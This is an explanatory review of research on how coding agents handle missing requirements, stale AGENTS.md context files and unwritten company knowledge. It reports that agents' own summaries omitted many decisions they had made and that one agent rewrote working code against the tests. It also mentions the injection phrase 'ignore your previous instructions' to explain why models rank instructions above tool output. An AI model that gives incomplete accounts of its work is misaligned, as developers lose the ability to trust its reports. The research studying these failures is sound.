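On larger projects, agents often fail to meet requirements even after learning them. *ICAE-Bench* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) had agents rebuild 480 open-source projects in 12 programming languages. The first request averaged 276 tokens, compared with about 6,800 for the full specification. Agents could ask up to 16 questions to find the missing requirements, some of which were architectural.

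Claude Opus 4.8 did best, passing 38.2% of the behavior tests, and GPT-5.5 passed 37.2%. But GPT-5.5 recovered more of the hidden requirements, 74% compared with 70% for Claude Opus 4.8. No model passed every test on more than 13 of the 480 projects.

The researchers then used 50 of the smaller projects to find out where information was being lost. They gave the agents the original vague request along with every recoverable answer at the start. Four of the six models still did worse than with the full specification, so separate answers seem harder to work from than one coherent document. This may also explain part of the 26-point gap in SWE-Clar, where the information that agents got by asking was scattered through a conversation.

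Giving the agent the same information in a form it could run made a large difference. The share of tests GLM-5.1 passed rose from 37.4% to 61.8% when its folder contained example inputs and outputs as runnable files, even though it could have obtained the same examples by asking. In Canedo's report on CodeSpec, agents also did better when their specification was a set of checks they could run.

### Asking too much

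An agent that asks about everything wastes the client's time, and a busy client may stop answering carefully. HiL-Bench therefore combines two measures into one score, Ask-F1. *Recall* is the share of gaps the agent asks about, and *precision* is the share of its questions that concern a real gap:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose a task has five gaps, and an agent finds four of them by asking 50 questions, only four of which are relevant. Its recall is 80%, but its precision is 8% and its Ask-F1 is 14.5%.

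More questions don't always produce better software. When Peng and colleagues limited GLM-5.1 to 8 questions, its software passed 22.9% of the tests. It passed 37.4% with a limit of 16 and 34.4% with a limit of 24. At the highest limit, the model learned more requirements than it did at 16, but it also asked more questions that the simulated client could not answer.

Short programming exercises are much easier to clarify. In *ClarEval*, Li, Wu and Chang (2026) wrote three ambiguous versions of each of 750 exercises: one without the goal, one without key technical conditions, and one with a vague term in place of a precise one. GPT-5-Coder recovered 95% of the missing conditions after an average of about 1.5 rounds of questions, while Qwen2.5-Coder needed about 2.4 rounds. Because a problem of a few lines has little room for missing information, a high score is weak evidence of how an agent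 would question a client about a whole system.

Agents can avoid some needless questions by reading the code first. In Ambig-SWE, Claude Sonnet 4 did this and asked about four questions per task. Qwen 3 Coder asked roughly six, including some that the code would have answered, and obtained only slightly more information.

A more elaborate method, by Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CONTRA*, keeps a question only if the answer would change what the program does:

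1. The model proposes many questions, each with two plausible answers.
2. It discards those that are irrelevant or that the request already answers.
3. For each remaining question, it writes three programs that assume the first answer and three that assume the second, then runs all six on the same inputs.
4. It keeps the question if the two groups consistently produce different results for at least one input.
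5. It asks one question at a time and drops any that an earlier reply has settled.

For the shop, one question might be whether a refund includes the delivery charge. The two groups of programs would refund different amounts, so the question is kept. A question about the name of an internal variable would be discarded because the answer would not affect the output.

Across four models, agents using the method asked about 38% of the points labelled necessary in the test, compared with 19% for agents simply told to ask when needed. Their precision was also slightly higher, at 45% compared with 42%. But the finished code improved only slightly. GPT-5.5's programs were correct 64.6% of the time, up from 62.5%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's were correct 57.3% of the time, up from 56.1%.

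The method also looks poorly suited to architecture. A program that calls the ledger directly and one that uses a message queue may produce the same records on ordinary inputs and differ only when the ledger is down. Unless a test simulates an outage, the method would discard the question of whether the shop must keep selling during one, which is probably the most important question to ask.

Fang and colleagues also built a plugin for Claude Code that lists an agent's unstated decisions after it has finished. In a demonstration, a developer asked the agent to add support for Brotli, a compression format, to the Python library Requests. The agent's own report made the work seem complete. The plugin listed five decisions, including one to leave the project's minimum version of another library unchanged, although that version was too old for Brotli. In a test on 40 small changes, 116 of the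 262 decisions the plugin listed were missing from the agents' own reports. The researchers did not measure how many of these would have mattered to a developer, and a long list takes time to read.

### Wording compared with the size of the task

*What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (Al-Haque and Johnson, 2026) found that the wording of a request is a much weaker predictor of an agent's success than the size and structure of the work. The study covered 45,769 tasks from 1,553 projects, and Qwen3-Coder-480B had attempted most of the tasks several times.

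For each task, researchers measured features of the correct solution, the project and the text of the request, then trained a statistical model to predict whether any of the agent's attempts would succeed. Using only the structure of the solution and the project, the model rated a solved task as easier than an unsolved one 86% of the time. Using only the wording of the request, it did so 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Adding the wording to the other measurements made almost no difference.

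The best predictors were the number of lines the solution deletes, the number of separate places it changes, and the distance between those places. Wording mattered most for tasks of medium difficulty. At least one text feature was among the five strongest influences on the prediction for 70% of these tasks, compared with 27% of easy tasks and 7% of hard ones.

This doesn't contradict SWE-Clar, because Al-Haque and Johnson measured grammatical features such as ambiguous pronouns, long chains of conjunctions and sentence length. "Record every payment in the ledger" is short and grammatically clear, but it leaves out what to do when the ledger is down. Improving a request's grammar is therefore unlikely to help much, but adding a missing fact can help a great deal. The study also covers only one agent, and mostly Python projects and changes to existing code.

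### Clients who don't know their own requirements

The simulated clients in these tests know every requirement from the start. Real clients may not have considered a question until somebody asks it, and may not have an answer even then. In the Upwork conversations behind SWE-Clar, an average of 69% of the requirements missing from the first request emerged in the first quarter of the exchange, and the rest came later. The simulated client could disclose all of them before any coding began.

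Its replies were also unusually reliable because the checking model sent back 561 of 4,418 for revision, about 300 of which contained errors. Most real clients have nobody to correct their replies. But a simulated client can also be less helpful than a person. A real client might answer a vague question by sending an old manual, while the simulated colleague in HiL-Bench answered "irrelevant question" to anything that did not match a prepared gap. Scores with real clients could therefore be higher or lower.

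Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, tested agents whose user lacks part of the requirements. In their main example, an online checkout keeps timing out, and the user asks for a module that retries the payment. The logs show that the first attempt has usually charged the customer and only the reply was lost. An agent that takes the instruction literally charges customers twice. A better agent reads the logs and ensures that each order is charged exactly once, a requirement the user never mentioned.

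The researchers built 64 tasks of this type, 40 in software engineering and 24 in research. Each has five requirements, of which the user's first instruction covers two at most. The agent can discover the others from the code, the records or experiments. One prompt told the agents to treat the instruction as complete, and another told them to treat it as evidence of what the user needs. A third group received all the requirements. The table gives the share of tasks completed at the first submission for four of the eight strongest models:

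| Model | Instruction taken literally | Instruction taken as evidence | All requirements given |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 10.9% | 64.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 3.1% | 21.9% | 75.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 18.8% | 25.0% | 81.3% |
| MiMo-v2.6-Pro | 10.9% | 28.1% | 81.3% |

Reading the instruction as evidence helped all eight models, but their task completion rates were still 53 to 67 percentage points lower than when they had all the requirements. Making the agent write a plan first did not raise the completion rate for any of the three models tested.

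Stating the requirements removes most of these failures. But the facts were already in the project, so the agents mainly lacked skill in finding and using them. In an audit of 100 failures, the agent replaced a rule documented in the project with one of its own in 25 cases. In another 21, it ran a check that showed the violation but did not fix it. Most of the remaining cases were other misuses of evidence or complete breakdowns, such as repeating the same command.

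It is less certain how often real users leave out such requirements. Liu and colleagues examined 100 recorded sessions between users and coding agents and found that 56% of the first instructions omitted something that later proved necessary. An agent could have inferred 52% of the useful later requirements from the project, but reading more of the files would not have been enough to infer the rest.

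Some of the remaining missing requirements may be decisions that nobody has made yet. If the shop's owner has never considered how long they are willing to stop selling during an outage, an agent won't find the answer in any log. The agent can raise the question and explain the consequences of each answer, but the owner has to choose.

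## Project instructions that do not match the code

An agent that can't ask the client can still read what the team has written down, much of it in context files such as AGENTS.md. The agents in *Constraint decay* and *SWE-Gate* had correct rules and still broke some of them. In real projects the rules can also be wrong, because the code has since changed or because they never matched it.

### Two kinds of claim

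Ghimire and Damian compared 3,602 context files with the code of 3,346 open-source projects. They checked *path claims*, which name a folder or file, and *dependency rules*, which restrict what one part of a program may import (use from another file or library). A context file for the shop might contain two of each:

```
Project structure
- src/payments/   charges customers' cards
- src/ledger/     records payments in the accounts

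Architecture rules
- Only src/ledger/ may import the accounts database library.
- Do not import oldqueue; we are removing it.
```

Path claims are easy to check. A program extracted 41,090 of them and looked for each path in the project. It could not find 5.3%, but some of these were examples or folders created when the project is built. Ghimire reviewed 180 of the missing paths by hand and judged 42% to be real errors, which gives an estimated error rate of about 2.2%. The estimate for READMEs, the introductory documents written mainly for people, was 3.5%. It is less precise, and the researchers regard the two rates as similar.

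Dependency rules are harder because developers write them in ordinary prose. A keyword search found 1,645 candidate sentences. Claude Opus 5.5 picked out the rules and rewrote each as a list of folders and forbidden imports, and Ghimire reviewed every result. About half of the sentences that stated a rule were impossible to check, for example because they named parts of the system that matched no folder. This left 184 rules from 115 projects. A conventional program then read the import statements in the code and reported any that broke a rule.

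The researchers replayed each project's history to find out when the errors arose. For every path claim, they checked whether the path existed in the commit that added the claim and whether it disappeared later. They ran the import check on the code from when each rule was written and on the latest version.

### Accurate paths and broken rules

Of 44,732 path claims that were correct when written, only 2.6% went stale. Developers or their agents fixed 61% of those, usually in the same commit that moved the code. Stale claims that nobody fixed at once tended to stay in the file. But the study followed a typical claim for less than two months, so it doesn't show how context files age over several years.

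Slightly more than half of the real path errors were there from the start. Some instruction files described folders the team had planned but never built, and others named files that seem to be invented.

The dependency rules were much less accurate. The code already broke 33 of the 184 rules (18%) on the day they were written, and nearly all of these stayed broken. Only four rules held at first and failed later. In 26 of the 33 cases, all the offending imports were older than the project's first context file, so agents following that file can't have caused them.

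| Rule, shortened | Forbidden imports when written | Forbidden imports in the latest version |
|---|---|---|
| Do not import the interface library MUI; we are removing it | 132 | 74 |
| Do not import `encoding/json` in business code | 107 | 107 |
| `pwndbg/dbg_mod/` never imports `aglib` | 30 | 31 |
| Do not depend on the old `pkg/og/` code, which we are phasing out | 21 | 21 |

The true share of broken rules is probably higher than 18%. The researchers re-examined 40 rules that had seemed intact and found that the program had missed violations of five. At that rate, it missed violations of about 16 of the 129 rules that had seemed intact.

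Many of the broken rules seem to describe the architecture a team wants rather than the one it has. This is clear from the MUI rule but not from the `encoding/json` rule.

Ghimire and Damian also asked whether agents break rules more often than people do. They examined 7,480 commits to code that a rule covered, of which 1,728 showed signs of an agent's help. Only 14 commits added a confirmed violation, including five of the agent-assisted ones (0.29%) and nine of the others (0.16%). The difference could easily be due to chance, since the 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.7 to 10.2, where 1 means no difference. Some of the other commits may have involved agents that left no trace. The researchers estimate that a firm answer would need about 54,000 commits.

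### Context rot

*Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development* (Treude and Baltes, 2026) uses the term *context rot* for the growing mismatch between a context file and its project. Treude and Baltes applied an existing README checker to 612 context files in 356 projects. The checker looked for paths and the names of functions, libraries and other code elements. It counted a name as stale if it was in the code when the team first added the context file but had since disappeared.

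The checker found at least one stale name in 23.0% of the projects. This figure isn't directly comparable to the 2.2% error rate because it counts projects rather than claims. An average project had about 50 references that the checker could verify, and one stale reference was enough to put a project in the 23%. The checker flagged only 1.27% of the references as stale, and when one of the researchers inspected 50 of these, 32 were definitely stale. However, the checker missed any name that a team had added in a later edit.

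Most of the broken dependency rules were wrong when they were written, so a team that only looks for instructions that have gone out of date will miss them. The term "rot" fits only instructions that were once correct, such as a path that was right until somebody moved a folder.

### When the text and the code disagree

An agent that reads "do not import `encoding/json`" and then finds 107 such imports has to follow either the instruction or the existing code, whereas a human newcomer would probably ask a colleague.

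Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, tested a similar conflict. They built 40 small Python projects in which the code followed one convention and the context file specified another. For example, the code might report messages through a logging library while the file specified plain `print` commands. Claude Code (running Claude Sonnet 5.5) and Codex CLI (running GPT-6 Sol) then added a feature to each project.

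The agents followed the outdated instructions file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict between the file and the code in 79 of 80 runs, but usually followed the file anyway. Codex mentioned the conflict in only two of its 80 runs. In 20 runs, Codex rewrote existing code to match the file, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those.

Xu and Wu attribute this to how agents receive information. The harness presents the context file as an instruction and the code as tool output. Developers train models to rank instructions above tool output so that a web page containing "ignore your previous instructions" can't take control of an agent. The same training may give an outdated instruction priority over current code.

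To test this, the researchers added a sentence to the user's instructions stating that the agent should follow existing code when it conflicts with the documentation. The share of choices that matched the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%, and Codex stopped rewriting working modules. This fits the explanation, although the experiment did not vary how the file reached the model.

The added sentence would be harmful in a project like the one removing MUI. The code has 132 MUI imports, so an agent told to follow existing code would probably add another. Xu and Wu tested only cases in which the file, rather than the code, was out of date. Ghimire and Damian recommend marking such rules as goals and listing the current exceptions. The shop's rule could read, "Do not use `oldqueue` in new code. Refunds still use it until the spring."

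Coding agents can do worse with an outdated rule than with no rule. In *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026) found that when a written standard contradicted the code, agents followed the standard in all 39 trials, even when the code was better. Agents chose the better code in every decision when the standard agreed with it, in 33% of decisions when there was no standard, and never when the standard was outdated. The researchers had not planned this comparison in advance. One outdated rule specified floating-point numbers for amounts of money, although the existing code counted whole cents. That format can't store most decimal fractions exactly, so a ledger that follows the rule may produce slightly wrong totals.

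### Outdated commands and locations

Wrong paths do less damage because the agent usually gets an error and looks elsewhere. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) tested three outdated instructions from real projects using 22 planted bugs. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 tried to fix each bug several times with the instruction outdated, corrected or removed, for 732 runs in total.

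| Outdated instruction | Runs in which the agent acted on it | Bugs fixed, outdated | Bugs fixed, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command for running tests | 78 of 80 | 79 of 80 | 79 of 80 |
| Procedure for adding a component | 55 of 80 | 79 of 80 | 77 of 80 |
| Location of a file | 0 of 84 | 84 of 84 | 84 of 84 |

The wrong location had no effect, but none of the tasks required that file. The wrong test command increased Sonnet's tool calls from six to about eight per run.

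The command also pointed to a folder that no longer existed, so it ran no tests, but the way the agents shortened its output made the computer report success. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs with the outdated command, the first check of the repair therefore tested nothing. The agents nearly always noticed and ran the right tests soon after.

The agents were asked only to fix a bug, and none of them corrected the context file or recommended correcting it in any of the 732 runs, so the problem would remain for the next session. In the projects Ghimire and Damian studied, most repairs to stale paths happened in the commit that moved the code, when whoever made the change knew both the old and new locations. That is probably the best time to ask an agent to update the file.

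### Whether context files help at all

In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested whether context files help agents complete tasks. They created 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known Python projects whose developers had written context files, and added 300 from the SWE-bench Lite benchmark. Four agents, using Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.1 mini and Qwen3-30B-Coder, attempted the tasks without a context file and with a model-generated one. They also attempted the 138 new tasks with the developers' own files.

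The developers' files raised the success rate by an average of 2.4%. Generated files lowered it by 0.5% on SWE-bench Lite and 2% on the new tasks. None of these changes was statistically significant. Costs rose by 20% to 23% with generated files, and by up to 19% with the developers' files.

The agents did follow the instructions. They used the package manager `uv` an average of 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more files, which helps explain the extra cost. However, descriptions of the project's folders did not help them reach the relevant files sooner.

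Together with Ghimire and Damian's results, this suggests that the most accurate part of a context file, such as its list of folders, may be the least useful, because an agent can list the folders itself. The agent can't tell from the code that the team wants to get rid of `oldqueue`, but rules like that are the most likely to conflict with the code.

Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, reached a more favourable result. They had Codex, running GPT-5.2-Codex, recreate 124 small pull requests from ten projects, with and without the project's AGENTS.md file. With the file, the median run took 70 seconds instead of 99 and produced 17% fewer output tokens. The researchers did not test whether the code was correct, and inspected only 50 results to confirm that the agent had made a serious attempt.

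The two studies partly measured different things, since an agent can finish sooner without solving more tasks. But they also seem to disagree about effort. Lulla and colleagues included only files that covered conventions, architecture and the project's purpose, and only changes of at most 100 lines, so the files may have been more useful for those tasks. Output tokens are only part of the cost, and the median number of input tokens rose slightly. Nobody has run both designs on the same tasks to see which difference matters.

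Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, suggests another explanation. A task can show an effect only if the agent sometimes passes it and sometimes fails, and these tasks differ between agents. Khatri tested two agents on real pull requests from three projects. Claude Code passed 53% of its runs without a context file and 56% with one, while Codex passed 59% without and 57% with. With at most 17 tasks per agent, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

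Khatri examined the failures that came closest to passing and found that most came from programming mistakes or a wrong approach, rather than from lacking a fact that the file could have supplied. The file did seem to save time in one project, where it warned that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. With the warning, Claude ran the full suite 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7 and took nearly a quarter less time, although this comparison covered only five tasks.

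Architectural rules may still be useful despite these results, because the success rates depend on tests, and Yu and colleagues found that passing tests is almost unrelated to respecting a project's design. A rule that keeps the payment service out of the ledger's storage may be valuable even if it never changes a test result. Mehtiyev and colleagues point out that such studies assume the files are correct, so wrong instructions may have cancelled out some of the benefit of the right ones.

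### Turning rules into automatic checks

A team can have a program enforce a dependency rule instead of relying on an agent to follow it. A *linter*, a program that inspects code without running it, can reject a forbidden import before the change is merged into the shared code. Ghimire and Damian cite a case in which developers ran such a check automatically on their changes and fixed the violations before each release. In an industrial study without that arrangement, fewer than half of the violations were gone after four months. The tool ContextCov turns the rules in context files into such checks.

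Nearly one rule in five would fail its check immediately, so these checks need a list of known exceptions. For MUI, the check could allow the 74 remaining imports and reject any new one. The team would shorten the list as it replaced the old code, and agents could use the list to see which examples not to copy.

Many decisions are too broad for a linter, but a language model may be able to check them. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Architectural Decision Violations* (Su, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 980 architecture decision records from 109 projects. Some records contained more than one decision, and the researchers kept 1,317 decisions in total. For each decision, a search retrieved the most similar pieces of code, normally five. A small model called Marco-o1 then judged whether the code followed the decision, broke it, or didn't provide enough information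 to tell. Three other small models made their own judgments after seeing Marco-o1's answer.

The researchers checked 305 decisions by hand. Marco-o1 was right about 91% of them, but all the models except Llama did worst when the code couldn't settle the matter:

| Correct answer | Marco-o1 | Mistral Nemo | Qwen3 | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code follows the decision | 100% | 96% | 98% | 79% |
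| Code breaks the decision | 88% | 77% | 92% | 85% |
| Code is insufficient to tell | 69% | 64% | 67% | 92% |

Llama recognised most of the decisions that code couldn't settle, but it was wrong about 42% of the decisions it classified this way.

At least one model misjudged 92 of the 305 decisions. About 42% of these concerned infrastructure and deployment, meaning where and how the software runs. For the shop, a decision to keep a second copy of the ledger in another data centre might appear only in the hosting settings. The researchers gave the models files in common programming languages, and this selection may have left out some of the relevant configuration. Another 26% of the misjudged decisions were general principles with no precise requirement to check.

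The 91% may be somewhat high, because the human reviewers saw the models' answers before judging for themselves. The researchers also told the models to count a decision as violated if the retrieved code showed no trace of it, although the relevant code might be elsewhere. The researchers treated decisions marked "proposed" as accepted, so some apparent violations may involve plans that the team never adopted.

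Larger models would probably misread the decisions less often, and misreading was the main cause of 45% of the errors. They would help less with the 28% that arose from missing or implicit context. It would be sensible to have the model flag possible violations and a person check them before anyone changes the code.

### Rebuilding the documents from the code

If a project has no decision records, an agent can try to write them from the code. *AgenticAKM* (Dhar, Vaidhyanathan and Varma, 2026) divided this work among several agents. One summarises the project, another checks the summary against the code, a third drafts the records, and a fourth reviews them. If a reviewer rejects a text, the agent that wrote it revises it, up to three times.

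Thirteen people with experience of 29 projects rated the resulting records without knowing how the researchers had produced them. The records from the group of agents scored an average of 3.8 out of 5 with GPT-5 and 3.9 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Records from a single prompt scored 3.3 with either model. The raters judged qualities such as relevance and completeness, so the scores don't show whether the records gave the teams' real reasons.

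*Can LLMs Extract Architectural Design Decisions from Source Code Commits?*, the commit study mentioned earlier, suggests that a model can miss the reasons for a design decision when working from a commit. In one example, the developers of Hadoop, a system for processing large amounts of data, had moved the calculation of users' limits out of a frequently repeated operation because it was causing a locking problem. Gemini 3 Pro listed the classes involved but did not mention the problem. When the researchers showed it examples of human-written decisions, its texts became shorter and more like real records, but often still left out the reasons.

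Code also can't show whether a team is happy with it. An agent that documents a project with 74 MUI imports may conclude that MUI is the team's chosen interface library, when the team is trying to remove it. If the agent put that conclusion in a context file, it would be telling the next agent to use MUI.

Rejected options are even harder to recover. If the shop's team rejected a queue in a meeting, the code contains no trace of the discussion. If the team built the queue and later removed it, old commits show the removal but may not give the reason, which was that the ledger booked a day's sales twice. A model asked to explain the direct call could still offer a plausible reason, such as simplicity, and later agents might then treat that guess as the team's reason. It would be safer to leave the reason blank until someone who was there can fill it in.

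## Company and domain knowledge that was never written down

When old commits don't explain why the shop's team removed its queue, the reason has to come from somebody who remembers it. Companies that have built software for years have many such gaps in their records. In 2026, OpenAI and Meta each described trying to give their coding agents knowledge that nobody had recorded in a usable form.

### A product written by agents at OpenAI

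*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a product that a team at OpenAI built without typing any of its code. The team started with an empty repository in late August 2025. Over the next five months, the company's agent Codex wrote about a million lines of code, and roughly 1,500 pull requests went into the product. Three engineers directed the agents at first, and seven by the end. Hundreds of colleagues have used the product, and Lopopolo estimates that writing it by hand would have taken about ten times as long.

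Early progress was slow. The agents could read only what was in the repository, so they did not know about decisions the team had made in chat, just as an engineer hired three months later would not. The team therefore began adding its decisions to the repository.

The team first tried one large AGENTS.md file, which failed. The file left less room for the task, agents couldn't tell which rules still applied, and it was hard to check automatically. The team replaced it with a file of about 100 lines that points to a folder containing design documents, product specifications, a list of known weaknesses, and plans with a log of decisions. Automatic checks look for missing links and outdated pages, and an agent regularly compares the documents with the code and proposes corrections.

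Documents alone did not keep the code consistent, so the team also enforced an architecture. Each business area has six layers, from data types to the user interface, and dependencies may run through them in only one direction. Features that every area needs, such as login, enter through a single interface. Linters, which Codex also wrote, reject code that breaks these rules, and their error messages include instructions for fixing it. When a written rule was not enough, the engineers turned it into an automatic check.

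The engineers decided what to build, turned users' comments into conditions that a feature had to meet, and checked the results. When an agent got stuck, they worked out which tool, rule or document was missing and had Codex add it. Agents did most of the code review. For a while the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up poor code, because Codex copied whatever patterns it found, including bad ones. Later they wrote down their principles and had agents search for violations in the background.

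OpenAI sells Codex and is reporting on its own work. No second team built the same product without the documents and linters, so the tenfold saving is a guess, and nobody can tell which of the measures mattered. The codebase was also new, which made the work easier because the people who made each decision were still around to write it down, and no customer relied on behavior from ten years earlier. Lopopolo cautions that other projects shouldn't expect the same results without a similar investment, and that the team doesn't yet know whether the architecture will stay coherent over several years.

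### Agents reading Meta's code

Meta (2026) began with an existing data pipeline of more than 4,100 files in three programming languages. Agents working on it often produced code that compiled but was subtly wrong. For example, two configuration modes used different names for the same operation, and confusing them gave wrong results without an error message. The code also contained dozens of values marked "deprecated" that the system still needed to stay compatible with existing data, so an agent that tidied up the code by deleting them would cause damage.

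Meta used more than 50 specialised agent tasks to document the pipeline. Some agents read every file and answered five questions about each part of the system, including how engineers usually change it, what tends to break, and what knowledge is buried in the comments. Others wrote 59 context files of 25 to 35 lines each, which further agents criticised and corrected. The files record more than 50 patterns that are not obvious from the code.

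In a preliminary test on six tasks, agents with these files used about 40% fewer tool calls and tokens. Meta also reports that guidance on complex changes now takes about 30 minutes, down from about two days of research and conversations with engineers. These figures measure effort, and Meta does not compare how often the agents' changes were correct with and without the files. Like OpenAI, Meta is describing its own system.

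At least some of this knowledge was already scattered through the repository, although Meta says it had existed only in engineers' heads. The agents found it by reading files, and the most valuable answers came from the question about comments. The agents did not interview anyone, so the 59 files omit any knowledge that had left no trace in the repository.

Meta also responds to research in which generated context files made agents less successful. It argues that the models in that research had been trained on the projects, whereas its own code is private. That can't be the whole explanation, because Gloaguen and colleagues saw no benefit from generated files on lesser-known projects either. Meta's files may still work better because they are short and agents load them only when relevant.

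### Rules that are already public

Writing knowledge down is enough in some domains but not in others. Tax law is public, and governments publish detailed instructions for applying it. Yet when *TaxCalcBench* (2025) gave models all the information they needed to calculate US federal tax returns, the best model got fewer than a third of them right.

Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026), in *Law And Order*, tested newer models on federal and state returns, and also had them turn the tax forms and instructions into a program that does the calculation. One rule limits how much state and local tax a household can deduct from its income. For 2025, the limit for most households with an income above $500,000 was

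limit = $40,000 − 0.30 × (income − $500,000), but at least $10,000

Suppose a married couple filing together earned $550,000 and paid $32,000 in state and local tax. Their limit is $40,000 − $15,000 = $25,000, so they can't deduct the remaining $7,000. If they had earned $620,000, the formula would give $4,000, so the minimum of $10,000 would apply. Married people who file separately use half of each dollar amount. A program that omits the minimum would still be right for the couple at $550,000, so testing only that case would not reveal the mistake. Later lines of the return use the deduction, and some lines depend on chains of up to 30 calculations.

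The table gives the share of returns for 2025 that were entirely correct:

| Model | Calculated directly | Calculated with web search | Wrote a program | Revised the program using test returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 38% | 66% | 95% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 40% | 64% | 52.5% | 95% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 40% | 48% | 55% | 92.5% |

The models had the tax instructions even when they calculated directly, so written rules alone were not enough. Writing a program helped because the computer then did the arithmetic, and test returns with known answers exposed many of the remaining mistakes. Judging by the percentages, the direct calculations probably covered 50 returns and the programs 40, so the comparison is not exact. The feedback also sometimes lowered scores. On the 2024 forms, GPT-6 fell from 100% to 86.3% and Claude Opus 5.5 from 92.2% to 76.5%.

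Even a perfect score covers only the situations in the test returns. The returns used for revision exercised 44% of the branches in the calculations, and the final set exercised 73%. Han and colleagues therefore compared 50 lines of Opus's tax calculations with the reference program for all possible inputs and proved that 43 were equivalent. Opus had made an error in six of the other seven. In the seventh, the error was in the reference program, which gave some widowed taxpayers $400,000 where the instructions specify $200,000.

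One of Opus's errors came from the format of the input file, not from tax law. Virginia grants an extra exemption for a spouse aged 65 or over. Opus wrote the rule correctly, but its program looked for a date of birth labelled "SpouseDOB" when the label in the file was "SpouseDOB:", with a colon. The program never found the date, so no spouse qualified by age. A tax lawyer checking the rule could easily miss this error, and a programmer who knew the file format might not know that the exemption existed.

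For public rules, then, a company mainly needs worked cases with trustworthy answers and people who can settle disputes about them. Tax forms suit this approach because they are written for ordinary taxpayers and each return has one right answer. Han and colleagues chose them over statutes partly because statutes require much more interpretation. Rules in accounting or medicine that depend on professional judgment would be harder to test this way.

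### Facts about the organisation

A fact such as "neither of our engineers has run a queue" takes seconds to write down, but a company has so many facts that it is hard for an agent to find the few that matter for a task. In *$\tau^\tau$-Bench* (2026), coding agents had to build customer-service agents for an airline, a retailer, a telecom company and a bank from each company's written material. The best combination, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, produced agents that passed 23.9% of the test tasks, while expert-built reference agents passed 82.2%.

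The bank was far more complex than the other companies. Its documents contained 2,969 separate facts, compared with 85 to 155 for the others, and a single banking task could draw on as many as 580. The coding agents could also talk to the client, but they used only 0.3% of their tool calls to do so. They had to design and test a working service as well as read the documents, so the gap between 23.9% and 82.2% doesn't measure reading alone. Still, a company that has written everything down can't assume that an agent will use the information.

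Facts about an organisation also go out of date. The shop may hire someone who has run queues for years, or postpone the new ledger until autumn. Neither event changes the code, so a check that compares documents with code won't detect that the document is now wrong. Someone has to be responsible for keeping each fact current.

### Reasons for past decisions

The reason for a decision usually fits in a sentence or two. An agent that knows why the shop removed its queue can check whether a newer design would avoid the problem. Writing the reason down is therefore nearly enough, if somebody does it while they still remember. The decision logs in OpenAI's plans are used to record such reasons.

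For older decisions, agents can look for evidence beyond the code. *From Code to Requirements* (2026) describes agents that search tests, configuration files, documents and issue trackers (lists of reported problems) as well as the code. They must consult at least two independent sources before accepting a finding, and report conflicts instead of quietly resolving them. At the shop, a customer's complaint about duplicate entries and a commit that removed the queue a day later would together be reasonable evidence of why the team removed it. Requiring two sources makes an agent less likely to present a plausible guess as the team's reason, but it also means the agents would not accept an accurate reason that only one engineer remembers.

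### Experienced developers in METR's trials

An early trial suggested that unwritten knowledge could make AI tools less useful in old projects. In METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), 16 developers completed 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and a random draw decided whether they could use AI for each task. They took 19% longer on the tasks where they could use it. They had expected AI to save them 24% of the time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

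The projects were ten years old on average and had more than 1.1 million lines of code. The researchers considered 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five. One was that, according to the developers, the AI did not use important unwritten knowledge about the project. The others were the developers' familiarity with the code, the projects' size and complexity, unreliable AI output, and excessive optimism about what AI could do. The trial did not separate these causes, so it can't show how much of the 19% slowdown came from missing knowledge. The researchers also thought AI might save a lot of time on small new projects, which fits OpenAI's later experience.

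The 19% slowdown is now out of date. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports a repeat of the trial, starting in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Developers from the original trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI (95% interval: 38% less to 9% more). New participants took an estimated 4% less time (95% interval: 15% less to 9% more).

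Becker and colleagues consider even these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks for the same reason. One participant avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it. The new trial did not measure the effect of unwritten knowledge, so the faster work doesn't show whether agents had become better at finding it or had only improved in other ways.

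METR's other studies from 2026 don't settle this either. In a METR (2026) survey of 349 technical workers, the typical respondent reported working three times as fast with AI and producing 1.4 to 2 times as much value. METR doubts the size of these gains because participants in the first trial had badly misjudged their own speed. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others did in eight hours with Claude Opus 4.6. The task was to speed up a single script, so it probably depended little on a project's history.

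### Impossible to write down, or only expensive

Naur thought that the most important part of programmers' knowledge could not be written down. *Hivemind* (2026), a proposal for sharing knowledge within organisations, favours the weaker claim that people could write down most of what they know if they were given the time. It quotes the philosopher Michael Polanyi's remark that "we can know more than we can tell", but attributes most unshared knowledge to people being too busy or having too few informal conversations. Some people also hide what they know, for example because they are competing with their colleagues.

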